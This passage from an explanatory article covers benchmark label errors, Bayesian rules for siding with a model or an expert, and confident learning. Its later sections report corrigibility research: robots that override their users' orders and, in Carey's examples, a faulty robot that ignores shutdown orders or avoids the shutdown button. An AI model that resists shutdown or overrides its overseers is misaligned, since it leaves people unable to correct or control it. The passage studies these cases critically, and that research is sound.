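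Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image-recognition networks on ImageNet. Correcting or removing the confirmed errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged, because most of the labels were already right. But correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 mislabelled photographs for which the workers had agreed on a better label. On these photographs, NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

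None of the networks had trained on these photographs, so NASNet can't have memorised their labels. It may have learned the annotators' habitual mistakes from the training set, which smaller networks have less capacity to do. Developers may also have chosen the designs of newer networks partly for their scores against the faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggested both explanations but didn't test them. They estimated that the mistakes would affect the choice of model if mislabelled photographs made up about 9% of the test set instead of 3%, because ResNet-18 would then be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

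### Humanity's Last Exam

Few people can check a question written for specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. The organisers wanted questions that the best models of the time couldn't answer, and offered $500,000 in prizes. They accepted a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong. Specialists then reviewed the questions that passed, but didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

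The rule for accepting questions also selects for wrong keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models were marked wrong on about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key and all of these got through, they would make up 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

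In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents together with independent experts. They found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

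Published papers that contradict an answer are strong evidence against it but not proof, since the papers can be wrong. The exam's rules also allowed questions based on unpublished research, which an agent searching the literature couldn't find.

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. They based this on a sample of 300 questions whose writers could reply to objections. For questions about chemistry, biology and health, a separate review found a rate of 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong, and whose judgement is final. The organisers had offered rewards for reports of errors and paid for an audit in which students worked through a sample of questions in full.

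### A corrected version of the exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the researchers chose between them or combined them. This gave 1,143 corrected questions. The researchers couldn't settle the remaining 689.

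One of the faulty questions concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently. The corrected answer is 100%, because each word has the same probability under both models. The question was about the method itself, though the original answer could be defended as a description of real hardware.

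| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The revised questions in the table are those for which the researchers changed the question or the answer, not just the explanation. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on these and about 8 to 12 points overall, so roughly a quarter of the text questions must have changed in a way that affects scores. As with ImageNet, the models' ranking stayed the same.

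The models had also been very confident in many answers that the original key marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions after the corrections.

These gains are to be expected from how the organisers chose the questions. If a model made the same mistake as a question's author, its answer matched the key and the organisers rejected the question. Most of the wrong keys that remained therefore counted against models. Zhai and colleagues also let models propose corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but a plausible proposal may have influenced them.

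### Language models as label checkers

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to look for wrong labels in four datasets. Each example pairs a source text with a statement, and the label records whether the source supports the statement. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The statement is "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label wrongly marks it as unsupported.

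The researchers gave 160 examples from each dataset to four language models, using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Two of the researchers then judged every example where this combined answer differed from the original label. They did so without seeing either one, and then discussed their disagreements.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label confirmed as wrong |
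|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The researchers sided with the models in just under half of the disagreements, and in more than two-thirds of those where the models' combined confidence was above 95%. Language models' measured performance was up to 15% higher with the corrected labels, because many of their apparent mistakes had been annotators' errors.

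### The bias of checking only disagreements

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it. This saved a great deal of work, but it would have missed any mistake that the models and the annotators shared. It also meant that the correction could raise a model's score but not lower it. A model gained a point if the experts rejected a label it disagreed with, and its score stayed the same if they upheld the label. It couldn't lose a point it had gained by matching a wrong label, because that label was kept.

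Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. Models A and B are each right on 810 of the 900 questions with a correct key. On the other 100, A is also right 90% of the time, but B has learned many of the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key. For each model, experts check every question where its answer differs from the key, and they always find the correct answer.

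| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right | 810 | 810 |
| Right answers where the key is wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong key | 10 | 60 |
| **True accuracy** | **90%** | **85%** |
| Score against the original key | 82% | 87% |
| Disagreements that the experts check | 180 | 130 |
| Wrong keys that they find | 90 | 40 |
| **Score after the corrections** | **91%** | **91%** |

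The original key puts B five points ahead of A, although A is actually five points better. After the corrections, the two appear equal. A's score is now only one point too high, because A shares few of the key's errors, but the audit raised B's score from two points too high to six. The audit of B also suggests that only 4% of the key's answers were wrong, when 10% were.

The solution is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. B matches the original key on 870 questions, 60 of which have a wrong key, so a sample of 100 should contain about seven errors. Scaling this up gives about 60 shared errors, and subtracting them from B's corrected score of 910 yields the true figure of 850. A sample of 100 allows only a rough estimate, since it could easily contain three or eleven errors, but even that would show that B's 91% is too high.

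Northcutt and colleagues ran this kind of check on ImageNet. Experts examined one randomly chosen unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 categories, spending about 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five. They judged 16% of these labels to be wrong. Since about 89% of all the photographs were unflagged, the audit had missed errors in roughly 14% of the test set, and the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. Most of the missed errors were in photographs where both the original label and the model's alternative applied, which made up 9.1% of the unflagged sample. The alternative was clearly better in only 3.2%.

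An audit guided by one model can also give that model an advantage. ResNet-50's predictions determined which ImageNet photographs the workers checked and which alternative label they saw. On the mislabelled photographs, ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second place after the corrections, just behind the closely related ResNet-18. The rankings may therefore have reversed partly because some networks make predictions similar to ResNet-50's, and not only because others had learned the annotators' mistakes.

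### Chemistry databases and their original sources

When a label was copied from another source, researchers can settle a disagreement between the model and the label by checking that source. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. The predictions consistently disagreed with some values in a widely used reference database that dates back more than 75 years. Pios assumed that the model was wrong, but the original papers showed that the errors were in the database.

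Similar molecules tend to have similar boiling points, so a mistyped value can differ noticeably from the prediction of a model that has learned the general pattern. Comparing the database with the original paper then shows whether somebody copied the number incorrectly, but not whether the original measurement was accurate. Pios's model also exposed a typing error in an older paper and inaccurate measurements from century-old studies that modern reference works had repeated. Confirming errors like these requires other evidence, such as a new measurement.

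Qazinform doesn't report how often the database was right and the model wrong, so the case shows that such disagreements can be worth investigating, but not how often. Qazinform also warns that AI systems miss real problems and flag accurate results as wrong.

*LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) applied the same principle on a larger scale, to a database of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by carbon-based molecules. Recent analyses had found substantial structural errors in nearly half of the entries in such databases. A group of AI agents compared the entries with the papers that first described the crystals and repaired 9,277 invalid entries, which was 69.1% of the database's entries that an existing collection had classed as unfit for calculations.

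### Errors planted in clinical papers

Researchers can also plant errors themselves, so they know which errors are there even if a model misses them. In a study published in 2008, researchers secretly added mistakes, such as a flawed method of randomly assigning patients to treatments, to three papers about clinical trials. The 607 reviewers who assessed the papers found 27% of the mistakes.

GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the test in 2026 with 15 language models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, and the weakest found more than half. The training data might have included the 2008 papers, so the team also tested the models on 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after that data ended. Without internet access, the best model found 99% of the errors in these trials.

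Both sets of papers contained the same 14 types of error, according to Gomenyuk (2026), *Large language models found methodological errors in clinical trials better than people did*, an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1. Two other language models graded the reviews against a fixed list of the planted errors. This is much easier than finding the errors, because the grader only has to check whether a review mentions each listed error.

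The comparison with people is not entirely fair. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, so many of them may have stopped once they had found a reason to reject the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah made this objection in *Science*, pointing out that a language model doesn't stop looking. The models could also draw on standards for clinical trials that were not yet in general use in 2008. In addition, journals usually ask several people to review a paper. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors and their oversights were unrelated, together they would find about 61%.

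These objections make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain the models' own results. Those results are much better than those from 2025, although the tests differed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because a researcher has to choose a type of mistake and insert it into an otherwise finished paper.

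False alarms are harder to measure than missed errors because a published paper can contain mistakes that nobody planted. GeekWeek reports that the models in Rust's study flagged errors in 14% to 29% of cases where the team had not planted any. The models also criticised unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went further than the results justified. Some of these criticisms may be correct, and counting them all as false alarms would assume that the journals' original reviewers missed nothing.

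## Choosing between a model's prediction and an expert's label

A biopsy, an original paper or a more senior panel can settle a disagreement between a model and an expert. But a developer with a million labels can't investigate every one, and a doctor may have to act before better evidence arrives. Both can use Bayes' theorem to choose between the model's answer and the expert's.

### The basic rule

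Suppose a model answers a yes/no question with confidence *p*, and an annotator who is right with probability *a* gives the opposite answer. The model is calibrated, so it is right on a share *p* of the examples where it has this confidence. If their errors are independent, the model is right and the annotator wrong with probability *p*(1−*a*). The reverse has probability (1−*p*)*a*. Given that they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

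*p*(1−*a*) / [*p*(1−*a*) + (1−*p*)*a*]

This is more than one half when *p*(1−*a*) is greater than (1−*p*)*a*, which simplifies to *p* > *a*.

If a model is 95% confident in one of two possible labels and an annotator who is right 80% of the time chooses the other, either the model is right and the annotator wrong, or the reverse. Assuming their errors are independent, the probabilities of these outcomes before comparing the labels are 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Given that they disagree, the model's label has a 0.19 / 0.23 = 83% chance of being right.

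| Model's confidence | Chance that it is right when an annotator with 80% accuracy disagrees |
|---|---|
| 60% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

The rule uses the model's confidence on the disputed example, not its average accuracy. So a model that is less accurate than the annotator overall can still be more likely to be right where it is most confident. The label-correction method that Claude agents found in 2026 applies the same formula, with a separate estimate of *a* for each kind of example.

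An annotator may also be more reliable when giving one answer than the other. Take a doctor who, like the general ophthalmologists in Krause's study, finds about 75% of cases of moderate or worse disease but raises false alarms on only 2% of the other photographs. If the doctor calls a retina healthy and the model is 95% confident that it is diseased, the chance of disease is

0.95 × 0.25 / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 83%

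If the doctor sees disease and the model is 95% confident that the retina is healthy, the chance of disease is

0.05 × 0.75 / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 66%

The model is equally confident about both photographs, but the doctor is more likely to be right about the second because this doctor rarely reports disease that isn't there.

All of this assumes the question has a right answer. If two people simply prefer different chatbot replies, neither has an accuracy to compare with *p*.

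### When the model and the annotator share errors

Suppose the model is 95% confident on each of 1,000 examples and the annotator is right on 800 of them. The table compares independent errors with the extreme case where the annotator repeats all of the model's mistakes.

| | Independent errors | Annotator shares all the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 800 |
| Only the model right | 190 | 150 |
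| Only the annotator right | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Share of disagreements where the model is right | 83% | 100% |
| Share of agreements that are right | 99% | 94% |

When the model and the expert disagree, siding with the model is the better choice in both columns. Shared errors cause harm when the two agree, because five times as many mistakes go unnoticed.

The rule fails if the annotator's accuracy rises with the model's confidence, as it will when the same examples are easy for both. An annotator who is right 80% of the time overall might be right 98% of the time on examples where the model is 95% confident. If so, the model's chance of being right when the two disagree falls from 83% to 28%. The annotator's accuracy, *a*, should therefore be measured on examples similar to the disputed one.

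It also fails if the developers checked the model's calibration against labels that contain the shared mistake. A confidence of 95% then means that the model's prediction matches the annotators' label about 95% of the time. If the annotators all mistake dust on the lens for disease, the model can report 95% confidence and be wrong about nearly every dusty photograph. A specialist who recognises the dust should overrule the model.

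### Poor calibration

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. If only 70% of the predictions a model makes with 95% confidence are correct, an annotator with 80% accuracy is more reliable. When the two disagree, the model has a 37% chance of being right.

Developers can correct general overconfidence with a temperature, the same adjustment that makes a chess network's choice of moves more or less random. They choose the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit a small set of clean labels. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) found that using ten labelled images reduced one network's average calibration error from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Using 5,000 images made almost no further difference.

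A single temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident only about some kinds of example. Suppose five-sixths of a model's 95%-confident predictions are for patients at one hospital, where 99% of them are right, and the rest are for patients at another, where 75% are right. The model is calibrated overall, since 95% of these predictions are right. But at the second hospital, a doctor with 80% accuracy is more reliable than the model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration as always relative to some way of grouping the examples. If all patients are put in one group, even a model that gives every patient the average risk of disease is calibrated.

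### Facts that only the expert has

A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know something that isn't in the file. In principle, a system that assigns each case to a doctor or a model should choose the doctor when

P(doctor is right, given what the system can see) > model's confidence

A system that chooses between the model's prediction and the doctor's label has no access to what the doctor knows, so it has to rely on the doctor's average accuracy. Suppose a doctor has decisive information that the system lacks in 40% of cases, and is right 99% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the others. The doctor's average accuracy is 81.6%. If the model is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, the system will always choose the model and be right 90% of the time. A system that could tell the two kinds of case apart would choose the doctor in the first kind and the model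 in the second, and its accuracy would be 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 90% = 93.6%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable whenever hidden information changes whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right. Doctors could say when they have such information, but that helps only if they can reliably recognise these cases. Yu and Kuncel suspected that people believe they have found decisive exceptions more often than such exceptions occur.

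### Combining the two answers

A developer can combine the model's prediction with the person's label. Kerrigan and colleagues start with the model's probability for each possible answer. They multiply it by how often the person gives the observed label when that answer is correct, then rescale the results to add up to 1. These frequencies come from a table of the person's errors, like those in the Dawid–Skene method.

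In one example, a person looked at a distorted photograph of a bear and answered "dog". The model gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%. Taking the person's answer into account lowered that probability only to 74%, so the combined answer was still right.

| Error rate | Model alone | One person alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| Distorted ImageNet photographs | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

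Although the model was less accurate than the person on both sets, adding it removed more than a third of the person's errors on each. This works because the model's confidence varies between examples. If the model and the person each gave only an answer, with no level of confidence, a weighted vote would always follow the one with more weight and could never be more accurate. When Kerrigan and colleagues made the model overconfident without changing its answers, the combined error rate moved towards the model's, and when they made it underconfident, the rate moved towards the person's.

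Combining the model's prediction with the doctor's label can also count the same information twice. Suppose 70% of scans that look a certain way show disease, and a model has learned this exactly. A doctor with 80% accuracy labels one of these scans as diseased. The formula raises the probability of disease to 0.56 / 0.62 = 90%. But if the doctor noticed nothing that the model missed, the probability is still 70%.

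Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on the distorted ImageNet photographs, where people and the model see the same thing. The best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination. They then used photographs of skin lesions and simulated the human expert with a second model. When this simulated expert saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, the best-calibrated image model produced the best combination. Private information therefore makes it more useful to combine a doctor's judgment with a model's prediction, even though it makes choosing between them harder.

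Combining a person's label with a model's prediction can also make a correct label wrong. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) presents a system for new users that measures both how often labels are corrected and how often correct ones are spoiled. Each user first labels a small set of examples with known answers. The system matches the user to a profile of typical mistakes, such as labelling horses as deer, and picks a model that has learned to correct that profile. It corrects the user's labels only if the underlying model is more accurate than the user on those examples.

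Suppose such a system corrects 60% of a user's wrong labels and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. A user with 80% accuracy gains 12 percentage points and loses 4, ending at 88%. A user with 95% accuracy gains 3 points and loses 4.75, which lowers that user's accuracy to 93.25%.

### Confident learning

These methods require knowing how accurate the annotator is, but many datasets contain one label per example and no record of who supplied it. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find suspect labels using only the labels and a model's probabilities.

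The probabilities must come from a model that did not train on the disputed label, because a large network can memorise a wrong label and then appear to confirm it. Northcutt and his co-authors split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and record its predictions for the fourth. They do this four times, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that has never seen its label. The method then works as follows:

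1. For each category, average the probability that the model gives to it across all the examples with that label. This average is the category's threshold.
2. Flag an example if the model's probability for some other category reaches that category's threshold. If several categories reach their thresholds, use the most probable one, and flag the example only if this differs from its label.
3. Count the flagged examples for each pair of categories, and use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.

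Suppose the thresholds are 60% for foxes and 80% for dogs. An image has the label "fox", but the model gives "fox" 20% and "dog" 90%. (The paper treats the two probabilities separately, so they needn't add up to 100%.) Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the image as a probable dog.

Separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some categories than others. If the model typically gives foxes 90% and dogs only 40%, an image with 55% for "fox" and 45% for "dog" is above the usual level for dogs and well below it for foxes. The method flags the image even though "fox" has the higher probability.

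For the third step, suppose 1,000 images have the label "fox". The model confidently places 600 of them with foxes and 150 with dogs, and the other 250 reach no threshold. Scaling these counts up to a total of 1,000 gives an estimate of 800 foxes and 200 dogs. A developer can drop the 150 flagged images, or the 200 images for which the model's probability for "dog" most exceeds its probability for "fox".

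Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others if the model's probabilities are good enough and annotators are equally likely to mistake any fox for a dog. Real annotators mislabel some foxes far more often than others. If they usually get a certain kind of fox wrong, a model trained on the rest of the data will learn the mistake and predict the same wrong label, so the method will not flag it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match the ones that people recognised.

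### Relabelling, dropping and adjudicating

A flagged label is suspect but not necessarily wrong. Northcutt's 2021 audit of ten test sets used confident learning to flag labels, and only about half of the flagged labels that workers checked were wrong. Replacing every flagged label automatically would have introduced many new errors.

The probability from Bayes' theorem helps a developer decide what to do with a training label. If errors are random, a yes/no label that is wrong with probability η is worth about (1−2η)² as much as a correct one. A replacement label that is 83% likely to be right is worth a little over 40% as much as a correct one, so relabelling the example is better than dropping it. A replacement that is 60% likely to be right is worth only 4% as much, so a developer with plenty of data loses almost nothing by dropping the example.

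Both options can introduce bias. Relabelling with a model's own predictions reinforces any errors it has learned. Dropping suspect examples removes unusual ones most often, so the next model sees too few of them. Adjudication is worth the effort for rare kinds of example and for test labels, where a mistake distorts every model's score.

Sometimes the problem is that two categories overlap. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet photographs of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so relabeling the photographs one at a time would not fix the overlap.

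Adjudicators also need to see some undisputed examples. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, send disputed examples to an adjudicator more often than undisputed ones, but give every example a known chance of selection. They can therefore scale up the results to the whole dataset, as with a sample of cases where a model and an answer key agree.

Chew and Williams use such samples to correct statistics calculated from a model's labels, such as how a comment's toxicity varies with its topic. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia discussions, their estimates had 10% to 17% less error than estimates from the adjudicated labels alone, provided that the ordinary human labels were somewhat informative. The method corrects results for the whole dataset but doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong. It also treats the adjudicator's label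 as correct.

### A more accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher

When labels will train another model, their value depends on more than accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, November 2026) shows that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

Suppose all the flats in a building are worth the same, and a student can learn only one value for each building. Supervisor A values half of the flats in each building 3 units too high and the other half 3 units too low. Supervisor B values every flat 2 units too high. A's average squared error is 9 and B's is 4. But A's errors cancel within each building, so a student trained on A's values gets every flat right, while a student trained on B's is always 2 units too high.

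Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases. The student's error is 3 when it can't reproduce the supervisors' largest error, and 6 when it can. A developer who weights supervisors by their own accuracy may therefore give almost no weight to the best teacher.

Li and Cai prove that the developer cannot always work out whom to trust by comparing the supervisors' predictions on unlabelled examples, however many the developer collects. Their proof describes two worlds in which each example has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*.

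- Supervisor 1 always predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so its student learns 2*u* + *z*.
- Supervisor 2 always predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*, so its student learns −2*u* + *z*.

The right answer is ½*u* + *v* in one world and −½*u* − *v* in the other. Because the features are unrelated, each average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients.

| Average squared error | Right answer is ½*u* + *v* | Right answer is −½*u* − *v* |
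|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

The examples, the supervisors' predictions and the students are the same in both worlds. Yet training on supervisor 1's labels makes the predictions worse in the first world and better in the second, and the best weights are reversed. Comparing the supervisors shows only how their errors differ, so it can't reveal an error they share.

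Clean labels provide the missing information. When *u* and *v* are both +1, the right answer is 1.5 in the first world and −1.5 in the second, so one correct label distinguishes the two worlds. If the clean labels are noisy, a developer needs more. In general, the extra error from choosing imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of clean labels. The number needed depends on how many differences between the students remain unresolved (at most one fewer than the number of supervisors), not on how complicated the student is.

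A small sample with clean labels can still omit the examples that matter. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up 1% of the data. The theorems also cover only numerical predictions by student models whose learning is linear in the labels, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data. These results don't show how often accuracy and teaching value differ in practice.

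### When a system can overrule a person

A developer who changes a label can keep the old one, ask someone to review a sample of the changes, and reverse any mistakes. When a deployed system overrides its user, it acts at once, and the user may have no way to undo the result. Being more likely to be right isn't enough to justify overriding the user, because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

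Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied such a choice in 2017 as the "off-switch game", in which a person can turn off a robot (any system that acts by itself) before it acts. In a simple version, a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and being turned off is worth 0. The robot thinks its action is good with probability *p*, and the person correctly judges whether it is good with probability *a*. Acting without permission is worth *p* − (1−*p*) on average. Letting the person decide is worth *pa* − (1−*p*)(1−*a*), which is larger when *a* > *p*, as in the basic rule.

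The answer changes if a bad action has a value of −10. With *p* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.80, acting alone has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, while letting the person decide has an expected value of 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. The robot should defer even though the person is more likely to be wrong.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) names two conditions for this kind of deference. The robot's uncertainty about its goal must be calibrated, and the person must be rational enough for their decision to carry information. An overconfident robot will calculate that it has nothing to learn from being switched off.

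### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

People also give orders that don't serve their own aims. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

In the model, an action's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes orders a worse one, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. With two options, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the person orders each one. The robot estimates the weights from past orders and chooses the action that scores highest, even if the latest order was for a different one.

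Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. Like Goldberg's models of psychologists, the robot applies the person's weights more consistently than the person does. Eventually, it follows an order only when that order is the best one. Its advantage over always obeying is largest with people who make many mistakes, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

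The result depends on the robot considering everything the person cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes speed and thoroughness but not noise. When its owner tells it to stop vacuuming at midnight, no weighting of speed and thoroughness explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and keeps vacuuming. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm, because they made the robot more obedient while it was learning, and it still reached the best possible result.

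Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first few orders (ten in the simulations) and checks whether each could be the best choice under its model. Unless nearly all of them could be, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

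### Errors in the robot's own model

Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot can fail to detect its own faults. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value, and a working robot can learn it from the person's orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54.

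The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. This leads to disaster in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 per game, more than the 1.45 that all the other games can add. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot treats a shutdown order as more evidence about what the person wants, because both possibilities look good to it. If the programmers make the robot shut down whenever it receives the order, the person can average 0.9 per game by asking for the safe action and shutting down any robot that refuses.

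The test that Milli and colleagues proposed can miss such faults. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the worse action every time, so if the better action is to shut down, the robot never shuts down again.

Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no reason to disable or avoid the module. In another of his games, a faulty robot that must obey the shutdown button takes a route on which the person can't press it.

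Later work makes it harder to rely on inferred preferences alone. *The Veto Variable* points out that behaviour can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are without further assumptions. For example, someone who orders a car to drive slowly on an empty road may value caution highly or may have misjudged the danger.

Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in general, neither benefiting people nor accepting correction guarantees the other. It restates three conditions from Carey and Everitt (2023): the system shuts down when told to, the person gives that order whenever the available information supports it, and an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. An obedient system can still cause a disaster if the person supervising it doesn't notice the danger.

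Companies that deploy chatbots have to settle these questions in advance. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rules OpenAI has published for its models. The core of these rules is a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. OpenAI also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.
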